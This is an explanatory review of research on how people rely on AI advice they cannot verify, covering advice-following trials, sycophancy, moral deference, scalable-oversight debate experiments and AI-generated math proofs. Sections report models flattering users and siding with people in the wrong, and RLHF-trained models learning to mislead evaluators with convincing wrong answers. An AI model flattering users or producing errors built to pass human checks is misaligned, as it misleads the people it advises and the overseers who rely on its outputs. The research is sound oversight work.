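About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The hobby figure is high because the chatbot gave advice in those conversations too, and people will readily try a game it recommends. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

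The researchers measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, social life and other matters into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. People who are ready to change something in their lives may simply be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

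### What following without lasting benefit shows

Most people follow the personal advice they get from chatbots, and on average it does them no measurable good. That average can't show whether people rely on chatbots too much, because it doesn't show how many followed advice they should have rejected. This invented example assumes that 100 people follow a chatbot's advice and that we know how each would have felt without it.

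| | Better by 1 point | No change | Worse by 1 point | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that makes no difference | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice that helps some and harms others | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

In the first row, people who followed the advice lost little more than their time. In the second, 30 people should have rejected the advice and 30 were right to take it. Luettgau and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden harm by counting people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse, and found about 6% to 8% in every group. This makes widespread serious harm less likely, although the measure would miss a bad career move that didn't worsen someone's symptoms.

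The trial also compared conversations on two different topics, so it did not isolate the effect of advice. A test of the advice itself would have everyone discuss a personal problem with a chatbot that gives advice to half of them and only asks the other half questions. Two or three weeks may also be too short for the benefits of advice to appear, since someone who has just started looking for a new job has put in effort but not yet benefited.

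Luettgau and colleagues are more worried that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. They interpret this as a failure to adjust reliance to the possible consequences. Yet people should follow high-stakes advice less often only if it is worse or harder to judge. In the trial, only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and harmful advice was no more common when the stakes were high. A second model filtered out such messages before anyone saw them. Participants had no way of knowing how good the advice was, though, so they may have been lucky to trust it. All the figures on following advice are self-reported.

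In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. But they measured overreliance by testing whether participants accepted an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item when some of those uses were impossible. Everyone can agree that an impossible use is an error, whereas there is rarely such agreement about advice on a partner. Someone who rejects the impossible uses might still accept bad personal advice.

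### Flattering advice

A chatbot that always takes Nora's side could affect her relationship even if it never gets a fact wrong. Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter users sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

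Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot either endorsed or criticized what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on seven-point scales when their behavior was endorsed rather than criticized.

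| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of the reply also varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants could repair the conflict by apologizing, taking the first step or changing their own behavior. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who were flattered apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who were criticized. The effects were about the same whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI, and whether its tone was warm or neutral.

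The experiments had no neutral comparison, because the researchers found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. So the gap could come from flattery making people stubborn, from criticism making them sorry, or from both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study in which three groups used a flattering, a neutral or a challenging chatbot and a fourth used none. The study tested whether flattery gradually changes people's attitudes towards their relationships, but comparing the four groups could also help separate the effects of flattery and criticism.

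In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is a rough standard for who was wrong, so a participant who comes to feel more in the right has moved in the wrong direction. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some of those 800 people may have done nothing wrong, and an apology from them would have been a mistake. If Oscar had been hitting Nora, a chatbot that made her less willing to repair the relationship would have helped her. The live experiment shows that flattery influences people, and the imagined conflicts are better evidence that it can move them in the wrong direction. All three experiments measured what people said or wrote, not whether they made peace.

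Newer models may flatter less. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when it gave relationship advice. Overall, the study found sycophancy in 9% of conversations about personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). These rates come from the company's own classifier and are not comparable with Cheng's. According to the study, what good guidance means and how to measure it remain open questions.

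### Moral advice that contradicts itself

Researchers can study moral advice without an answer key by giving people opposite advice on the same question. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on how the question was worded. The researchers kept three answers on each side.

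The researchers then showed each participant one of the six answers, followed by a version of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. In one version, you can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, you can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. In both, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it. The effect was about the same when the researchers attributed the answer to a human moral adviser.

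The participants' judgments depended on which advice they happened to read, and we can see this without knowing which advice was right. If there is a right answer, half of them got bad advice and moved towards it. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. They can't all have been right, because the judgments they said they would have made also differed according to the advice they had read.

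As planned in advance, the researchers analyzed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who skim a chatbot's answer may be influenced less. Also, few people have firm views about what to do about a runaway trolley, unlike whether to leave a partner. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended the work in two studies with 1,925 people. It found that the advice influenced many decisions but not all, and that decisions based on negative emotions were among those it did not influence.

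Whether moral advice comes with reasons seems to matter less than one would hope. In a follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that people accepted advice without an argument as readily as advice with one. *Justification optional*, the published version, reports 1,269 participants and the same result for advice attributed to a human. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Another explanation is that a bare recommendation prompts people to come up with their own arguments for it, which is easy with the trolley problem.

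In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett had a chatbot defend its advice on everyday dilemmas with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, but absurd reasons seemed to make advice less persuasive. This suggests that people check whether advice looks acceptable and go along with it if it does.

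### Users who ask for a verdict

Experimenters choose the question and supply the advice, so their results don't show how often people choose to hand over such judgments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models classified the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy, and one scale measured how far users had delegated value judgments.

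| Level | Typical behavior |
|---|---|
| None | The chatbot helps users clarify their own values |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask its opinion but keep the final say |
| Moderate | Users regularly ask it to judge, as in "tell me if I'm a good person" |
| Severe | Users systematically hand over moral judgment, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance" |

Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also rated how far a conversation could distort a user's beliefs and how far users delegated important actions, such as writing a breakup message. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or higher on one of the three scales, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users who delegated value judgments to at least a moderate degree nearly always asked for verdicts outright ("am I wrong?") and rarely argued with the answer.

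The 8% depends on where the classifier draws the line between mild and moderate. Its ratings on a four-level scale were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a mild case rated "moderate" still counts as within one level.

These ratings describe only a risk. Sharma and colleagues looked for regret as evidence that something had actually gone wrong. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that the chatbot drafted, then returned to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, and the researchers found no comparable signs for value judgments. But they could see only one conversation at a time. If Nora left Oscar and regretted it a month later, she might never mention it to the chatbot.

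### Was Nora better off later?

Without an answer key, researchers need another standard for whether Nora relied on the chatbot appropriately. Luettgau and colleagues measured later well-being. One advantage of this measure is that Nora's life won't go well just because she approves of her decision. But the timing of the measurement matters a great deal. Two weeks after a breakup, she will probably feel awful even if leaving was right. Two years later, her answer would be more informative, but by then a new job or an illness may have affected her more than the breakup did. Random assignment can separate these influences on average across a large group, but not for Nora individually.

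The strongest objection to judging the advice by Nora's well-being is that happiness may not have been her goal. Suppose Oscar were seriously ill instead of out of work. Nora might stay to look after him, be less happy for years, and believe throughout that she had done the right thing. If well-being is the standard, a chatbot that helped her reach this decision gave her bad advice.

### Does she endorse the decision on reflection?

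A second standard is whether Nora, judging by her own values, stands by the decision some time later, after considering how it came about, including what the chatbot got wrong or left out. This reflection is essential because immediate approval is a poor guide. In Sharma's data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, even when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Krügel's participants also stood by judgments that were partly due to chance.

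The strongest objection is that a choice can change the values by which Nora later judges it. The philosopher L. A. Paul develops this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul's best-known example is having a child. People can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and becoming a parent may change what they care about most.

If Nora leaves Oscar and has a child with someone else, she may come to love that child so much that she can't wish she had stayed. If she stays, she may care most about the life she and Oscar have built, and be relieved that she never had children. In both cases she would endorse her decision after careful reflection, so the chatbot would pass the test whichever way it advised her. Writing assistants raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because they can shift people's opinions as they type.

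Researchers could instead use the values Nora holds today, but she has never been a parent, and it isn't obvious that she should overrule a later self who knows what parenthood is like. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

Endorsement is still a useful test when it is missing. If a person reflects on a decision and rejects it by both her old values and her new ones, something probably went wrong. The users who wrote "it wasn't me", for example, had not developed new values that justified the message.

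### Did she decide by her own reasons?

The third standard concerns how Nora decided, regardless of the outcome. She meets it if she can explain her decision by things she cares about and those reasons actually led her to it. Asking her isn't enough to establish this, since Krügel's participants, as a group, underestimated how much the advice had influenced them. She could write down what matters most to her before she opens the chatbot, and researchers could then check whether her decision follows from that list.

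A stronger test would give people opposite advice. Suppose a chatbot argues to half of a large group that they should leave their partners and to the other half that they should stay, and the two halves then lean in opposite directions. They may still be thinking for themselves, since the argument they read may have been a good one. Researchers could then show everyone the arguments for both sides. If the two halves now reach similar decisions, people are probably relying on their own reasons. If the halves still differ, many people are holding on to whatever they heard first. This test would be unethical for real breakups, but it could work for smaller decisions.

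The objection to this standard is that people's own reasons can be bad. A frightened person who reasons her way into staying with a violent partner would meet the standard, but she would fail it if she left because a wise friend she trusted told her to. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself, and judge it by whether it leads people to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that don't fit their own values.

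The three standards can disagree about the same decision:

| What happens | Better off | Endorses it | Own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora asks for a verdict, leaves, and is happy and glad she did | Yes | Yes | No |
| She leaves because she wants children, stays single and lonely, and would do it again | No | Yes | Yes |
| She leaves for the same reason and later wishes she had stayed | No | No | Yes |
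| The chatbot talks her into staying, and she is comfortable but feels she gave up what she wanted | Yes | No | No |

### Taking a moral claim on someone else's word

Philosophers disagree about moral deference, which means believing a moral claim because someone else says so, without seeing for oneself why it is true. If a chatbot says that a lease requires two months' notice, a tenant can believe it without knowing any housing law, provided the chatbot is reliable. It seems stranger for someone to believe that leaving an unemployed partner is wrong, and to stay, only because a chatbot said so.

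Alison Hills gives one explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Nora can gain moral knowledge from someone else's word, but not moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to judge similar cases. Without that understanding, she can do the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right. If Oscar asks why she stayed, "the chatbot told me to" would probably hurt him. She also wouldn't know what to do if he found a job next week. People don't expect this kind of understanding from a tenant who gives two months' notice.

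Choosing whom to trust is harder for moral advice than for factual predictions. People can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but to check a moral adviser's record they have to use their own moral judgment, which is what they wanted help with.

David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. If Nora has good reason to think that someone else judges such questions better than she does, perhaps because she knows she is unfair when angry, then following her own judgment makes her more likely to wrong Oscar. Wanting to work the question out herself is a poor excuse for taking that risk, and she can defer now and try to understand later. Many people ask a sensible friend for moral advice, and doing so usually seems responsible rather than lazy.

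I find Enoch's reply convincing for a friend whose judgment Nora has known for years.

This argument depends on having good reason to think that the adviser judges better, so it gives much less support for deferring to a chatbot. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* reports that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. But people also rate flattering advice highly, so these ratings can't replace a record of good judgment.

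Enoch's argument also fits only part of Nora's question. Someone else may judge better than she does what she owes Oscar, but how much she wants children depends on her. A friend might notice that she looks happy around her nieces, but that is evidence for Nora to consider, and she can still say the friend has misread her.

Nora can test whether the chatbot is judging the conflict or just agreeing with her. She could start a new conversation, describe the same events as Oscar would, and ask whether he is in the wrong. If the chatbot sides with whoever is typing, its verdict gives her no reason to defer to it. If it reaches the same verdict both times, it has passed a minimal test, but the verdict could still be wrong.

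## Experiments in which only the researcher knows the answer

Nobody has an answer key for Nora's question, but for other questions, researchers can have a key while the participant has no way to check the answer. Suppose Priya has to say why a character in a science fiction story left his ship, and a chatbot with access to the full story gives her an answer with reasons. She hasn't read the story and isn't allowed to, so she can't check the answer. The researcher can still score her decision, because people who read the whole story have already answered the question.

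Most of these experiments come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. The researchers mainly want reliable human verdicts for training such systems, but their experiments also measure how people rely on a source they can't check.

### How sandwiching works

The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021. She called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of specialists. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, explain it with Cotra's example of medical advice:

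1. Researchers choose a task at which a model could do better than most people but is less reliable than specialists. A language model has read more medical research than any one doctor, along with a lot of outdated research and uninformed posts.
2. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice out of the model. They can question it in any way they like, but they can't ask a doctor or look anything up in the medical literature.
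3. They stop when they are convinced that the advice is good.
4. Doctors judge the advice.
5. If it isn't good enough, the researchers try another method and start again.

The doctors affect the score but not the users' decisions, so researchers can measure reliance even though users can't check the answers. Accepting a wrong answer counts as overreliance, but it doesn't show that Priya was careless. A physician who misses a planted error could have caught it by reading more closely, whereas Priya has only the chatbot's answer to go on. Over many questions, her score shows whether her way of deciding whom to believe separates right answers from wrong ones.

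Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version, in which participants could only chat with the model and an answer key replaced the specialists. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The researchers hired five people for each set but left out one from each who did better alone than the model did, because the design requires a model that is better than the participants but worse than specialists.

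| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, alone | 57% | 54% | 6 |
| Exam questions, with the model | 75% | 80% | 12 |
| Stories, alone | 49% | 38% | 17 |
| Stories, with the model | 77% | 75% | 7 |

People with the model also did better than the model alone, which got at most 66% of the exam questions and 67% of the story questions right.

### When confidence rises faster than accuracy

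The last column shows calibration error, which measures how far people's confidence is from their accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and average the differences. If someone is right on 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of, and their accuracy matches their confidence at every other level too, their calibration error is 0.

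In both sets, confidence rose more than accuracy. This was an improvement for the stories, because people working alone had been too unsure of themselves. On the exam questions, people started out well calibrated and became overconfident. The researchers also combined the four participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of them.

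In a hypothetical example, Priya answers 100 questions alone and 100 similar ones with an assistant. She is equally sure of every answer within each set.

| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 55 | 70 |
| Confidence in each answer | 55% | 90% |
| Wrong answers she expects | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong answers she gives | 45 | 30 |

Suppose she asks a specialist about any answer she is less than 80% sure of. Alone, she asks about all 100 and acts on none of her mistakes. The assistant makes her more accurate, but with it she asks about none and acts on 30 wrong answers.

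To decide which answers to take to the specialist, she has to be surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. If she said "70%" for every answer in the second set, her confidence would match her accuracy exactly, but it wouldn't help her choose among them.

### One adviser or two

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help people in Priya's position. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and she decides which is right. This should work if lying is harder than refuting a lie. To test it, researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

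*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as advisers, most of them from New York University's debate team. The advisers had read a story that the judges hadn't. The judges saw the arguments and short quotations that the software certified as genuine. The researchers also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human advisers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions with a newer model, which wrote 16 versions of each argument so the software could pick the most persuasive.

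| Advisers | Judges' accuracy with one adviser | Judges' accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

Debate made no difference to judges' accuracy when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. With GPT-4 as the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

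That suggests a single adviser becomes more dangerous as it gets better at persuading. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI models as judges. Making single advisers more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, but making debaters more persuasive raised it, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

Debate also helped judges' confidence. Michael and colleagues had judges state a probability for each answer and scored them with this formula:

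judge's score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued the session

A judge who is certain and right scores 0 before the length penalty. One who says 50–50 scores −1, and one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3. Over many questions, judges get the best score by reporting what they believe.

With one human adviser, judges picked the right answer 74% of the time but scored −1.24 on average. They would have scored −1 by saying 50–50 at the start and stopping. The length penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of the −1.24. If they had simply been 74% sure of their choice every time, their average before the penalty would have been:

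0.74 × log₂(0.74) + 0.26 × log₂(0.26) = −0.83

They chose fairly well but were too confident when they were wrong. Judges of human debates scored −0.89, and their calibration error was 11 points instead of 17. But these judges were still overconfident, and were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

The judges in Khan's experiment, by contrast, were underconfident after debates. A supervisor with limited time could still use their confidence to choose which verdicts to recheck. The judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Accuracy on the rest works out to about 77%.

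*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser. The main difference is that chatbots aren't wrong half the time, but that doesn't make the judge's job easy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging an AI they knew to be usually but not always right, and concluded that it is hard to give them meaningful help.

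### Debate without a hidden text

Priya can be fairly sure of an answer if a debater quotes the line in which the character says why he left, and software confirms the quotation. Most hard questions have no such line. Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

Later studies tested debate without this advantage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. On tasks with no hidden text, weaker judges did little or no better after a debate than when they answered the question directly.

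*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19, including some with mainstream views and some who were skeptical of the scientific consensus. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, and the difference was larger for the mainstream judges. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after became more confident in their mistakes, by 20.0% with one adviser and 9.9% with debate.

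Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical subjects, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never flew will probably also pick the wrong answer about American policy towards them.

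| Human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a weighted vote in a group | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

Debate helped, but by less than it first appears. The debate group started 10 points below the group with one adviser, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only 9 points ahead. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The last row of the table doesn't support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carries over to related questions, because chance could easily explain the difference. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, so each had only about a hundred.

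Here too, judges who were very sure after a debate were right more often. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Human judges have done better with debate than with a single adviser in most of these comparisons, and the newer studies haven't overturned that. The size of the advantage seems to depend on whether the debaters can point to something the judge can trust. This is plausible but unproven, because the studies also differ in their subjects, their models and what the judges believed beforehand.

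### Training that makes errors harder to spot

In all these experiments, researchers told the advisers which answer to defend. A model may also learn to defend wrong answers without anyone intending it. Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce outputs that get high predicted ratings. If the raters can't distinguish a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

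*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had the correct verdicts, which came from readers with no time limit for the answers and from a much larger set of tests for the programs.

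| Training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model was trained, but its outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 59% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing. They put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. Those judging answers used the full three minutes both times, and those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

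On the passage questions, evaluators were now also completely sure of more wrong answers. The exact confidence levels mean little, because the way the researchers paid evaluators discouraged them from saying they were unsure.

When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead of for seeming correct, its answers improved and it misled people far less often, so the cause seems to be the flawed reward rather than this kind of training in general. But the models were tiny by today's standards, and evaluators with an hour per question might have caught many of the errors. For programs, the training replaced human ratings with a reward for passing the two simplest tests, which the researchers had found to be a good imitation of how people check code. The size of the effect in current chatbots is therefore unknown.

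The result still undermines the common practice of measuring progress by how often people approve of a model's answers. If a new model has a higher approval rate than the old one, its answers may be better or its errors may be harder to see, and researchers can't tell which without an answer key.

### Do the results apply to questions without a key?

All of these experiments depend on the assumption that people judge questions the same way when the answer is hidden from them as when nobody knows it. If that is false, the results apply only to material such as short stories and exam questions.

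The main reason to think these findings carry over to open questions is that Priya reads the same arguments and can check just as little, whether or not the researcher has an answer key. Some of the judges' mistakes can also happen without a key, since an adviser can hold back evidence on an open question too. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken verdicts with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get important evidence from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer.

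But researchers often reveal the answers to participants. Bowman's and Michael's participants learned the right answer after every question, so they could work out whom to believe and how sure to be. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser that had always been right, always been wrong, or been right half the time.

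| | Followed a helpful adviser | Followed an unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust a bad adviser only if someone told them the right answers, and nobody can do that for questions without an answer key. Experiments with feedback therefore probably make people look better at judging advisers than they would be on open questions. Khan's judges did well without feedback during the test, but they had been trained beforehand and could rely on verified quotations.

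Feedback on earlier questions didn't prevent unwarranted confidence either. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. The adviser was right about half the time, so anyone who could tell its good arguments from its bad ones would have become more accurate. Instead, participants' accuracy fell from 51% to 47%, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. Part of that rise was to be expected, because the researchers had picked questions on which confidence was unusually low.

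Questions with an answer key are also unusual. Michael's and Khan's teams used only questions on which every reader with enough time had agreed. A question may be open because people who have seen all the evidence still disagree, or because the argument for the right answer is too long for a judge to follow. Michael and colleagues add that their judges had to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. When someone asks her own question, the best answer can depend on her circumstances and values, as it did for Nora.

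The gap between judge and adviser may also be wider in future. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues of oversight in four games, including debate. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger. A commenter on Cotra's original post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, worries that people may understand a problem too poorly to ask the right questions about a design that looks good.

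These objections weaken the encouraging results more than the discouraging ones. If people accept convincing errors on questions that careful readers find clear, we have little reason to expect them to do better on questions that experts can't answer either. Good results on clear questions are much weaker evidence that people will do well on unclear ones.

Researchers could test part of the assumption with questions that are open now but will have answers later, such as the outcome of an ongoing clinical trial. Judges would hear one adviser or a debate, then record their verdict and confidence before anyone knew the result. Nobody could give them feedback in time, and the researchers couldn't choose only questions on which experts already agreed. If debate still improved accuracy and calibration, the assumption would be better supported, though the test couldn't cover questions that never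 get an answer.

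## AI results that nobody can yet check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. They addressed open questions, so the company had no known answers to check them against. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

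Suppose Rosa, a number theorist, could save a year of work by using one of these results. She can't follow its proof, and if the result is false, whatever she builds on it may be wrong too. A real number theorist, Dongryul Kim, is in a similar position. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture spared him several technical complications. But nobody has verified the proof yet, and Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

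### What people have confirmed and refuted

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

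A computer has checked proofs of about 42% of the main results, and OpenAI says some of the rest could contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Progress is slow because the manuscripts are hard to read. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee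 recounts that a colleague said he would have put another paper "straight into the bin" as a journal editor.

The withdrawal rate was 0.4% (3 of 722), but this includes only the fatal errors people found in one day. A manuscript that has drawn no complaint may be correct, or it may contain a mistake that nobody has read far enough to find.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

The computer checks use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement in Lean, and a person or an AI then writes the proof in it too. Lean's kernel, which does the checking, accepts the proof only if every step follows. If the code contains no placeholder for a missing step and no extra assumptions, Rosa can believe the formal statement without trusting the model that wrote the proof.

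However, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. For example, the equation *x* − 5 = 0 has no solution below 5. But if someone declares *x* to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a proof that such a solution exists, because it defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. The proof is valid, but it proves a different statement from the one a reader would have in mind.

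A paper may also contain a different argument from the code published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors and produced a correct proof. Lean accepted the code, although the written proof was still wrong.

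They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company published a written proof and Lean code in September. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the code is weaker because it needs five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Rosa could therefore cite the main theorem with some confidence, but she would need separate support for a lemma that appears only in the paper.

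| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the code prove the formal statement? | Lean |
| Does the formal statement match the open problem? | A person who compares them |
| Is the argument in the written paper sound? | A person who checks the paper itself |
| Is the result new? | Someone who knows the literature |

In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The result covers only half of the official prize problem. Five physicists whom OpenAI convened compared the formal statement with the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long and that the physicists "do not claim to fully understand" it.

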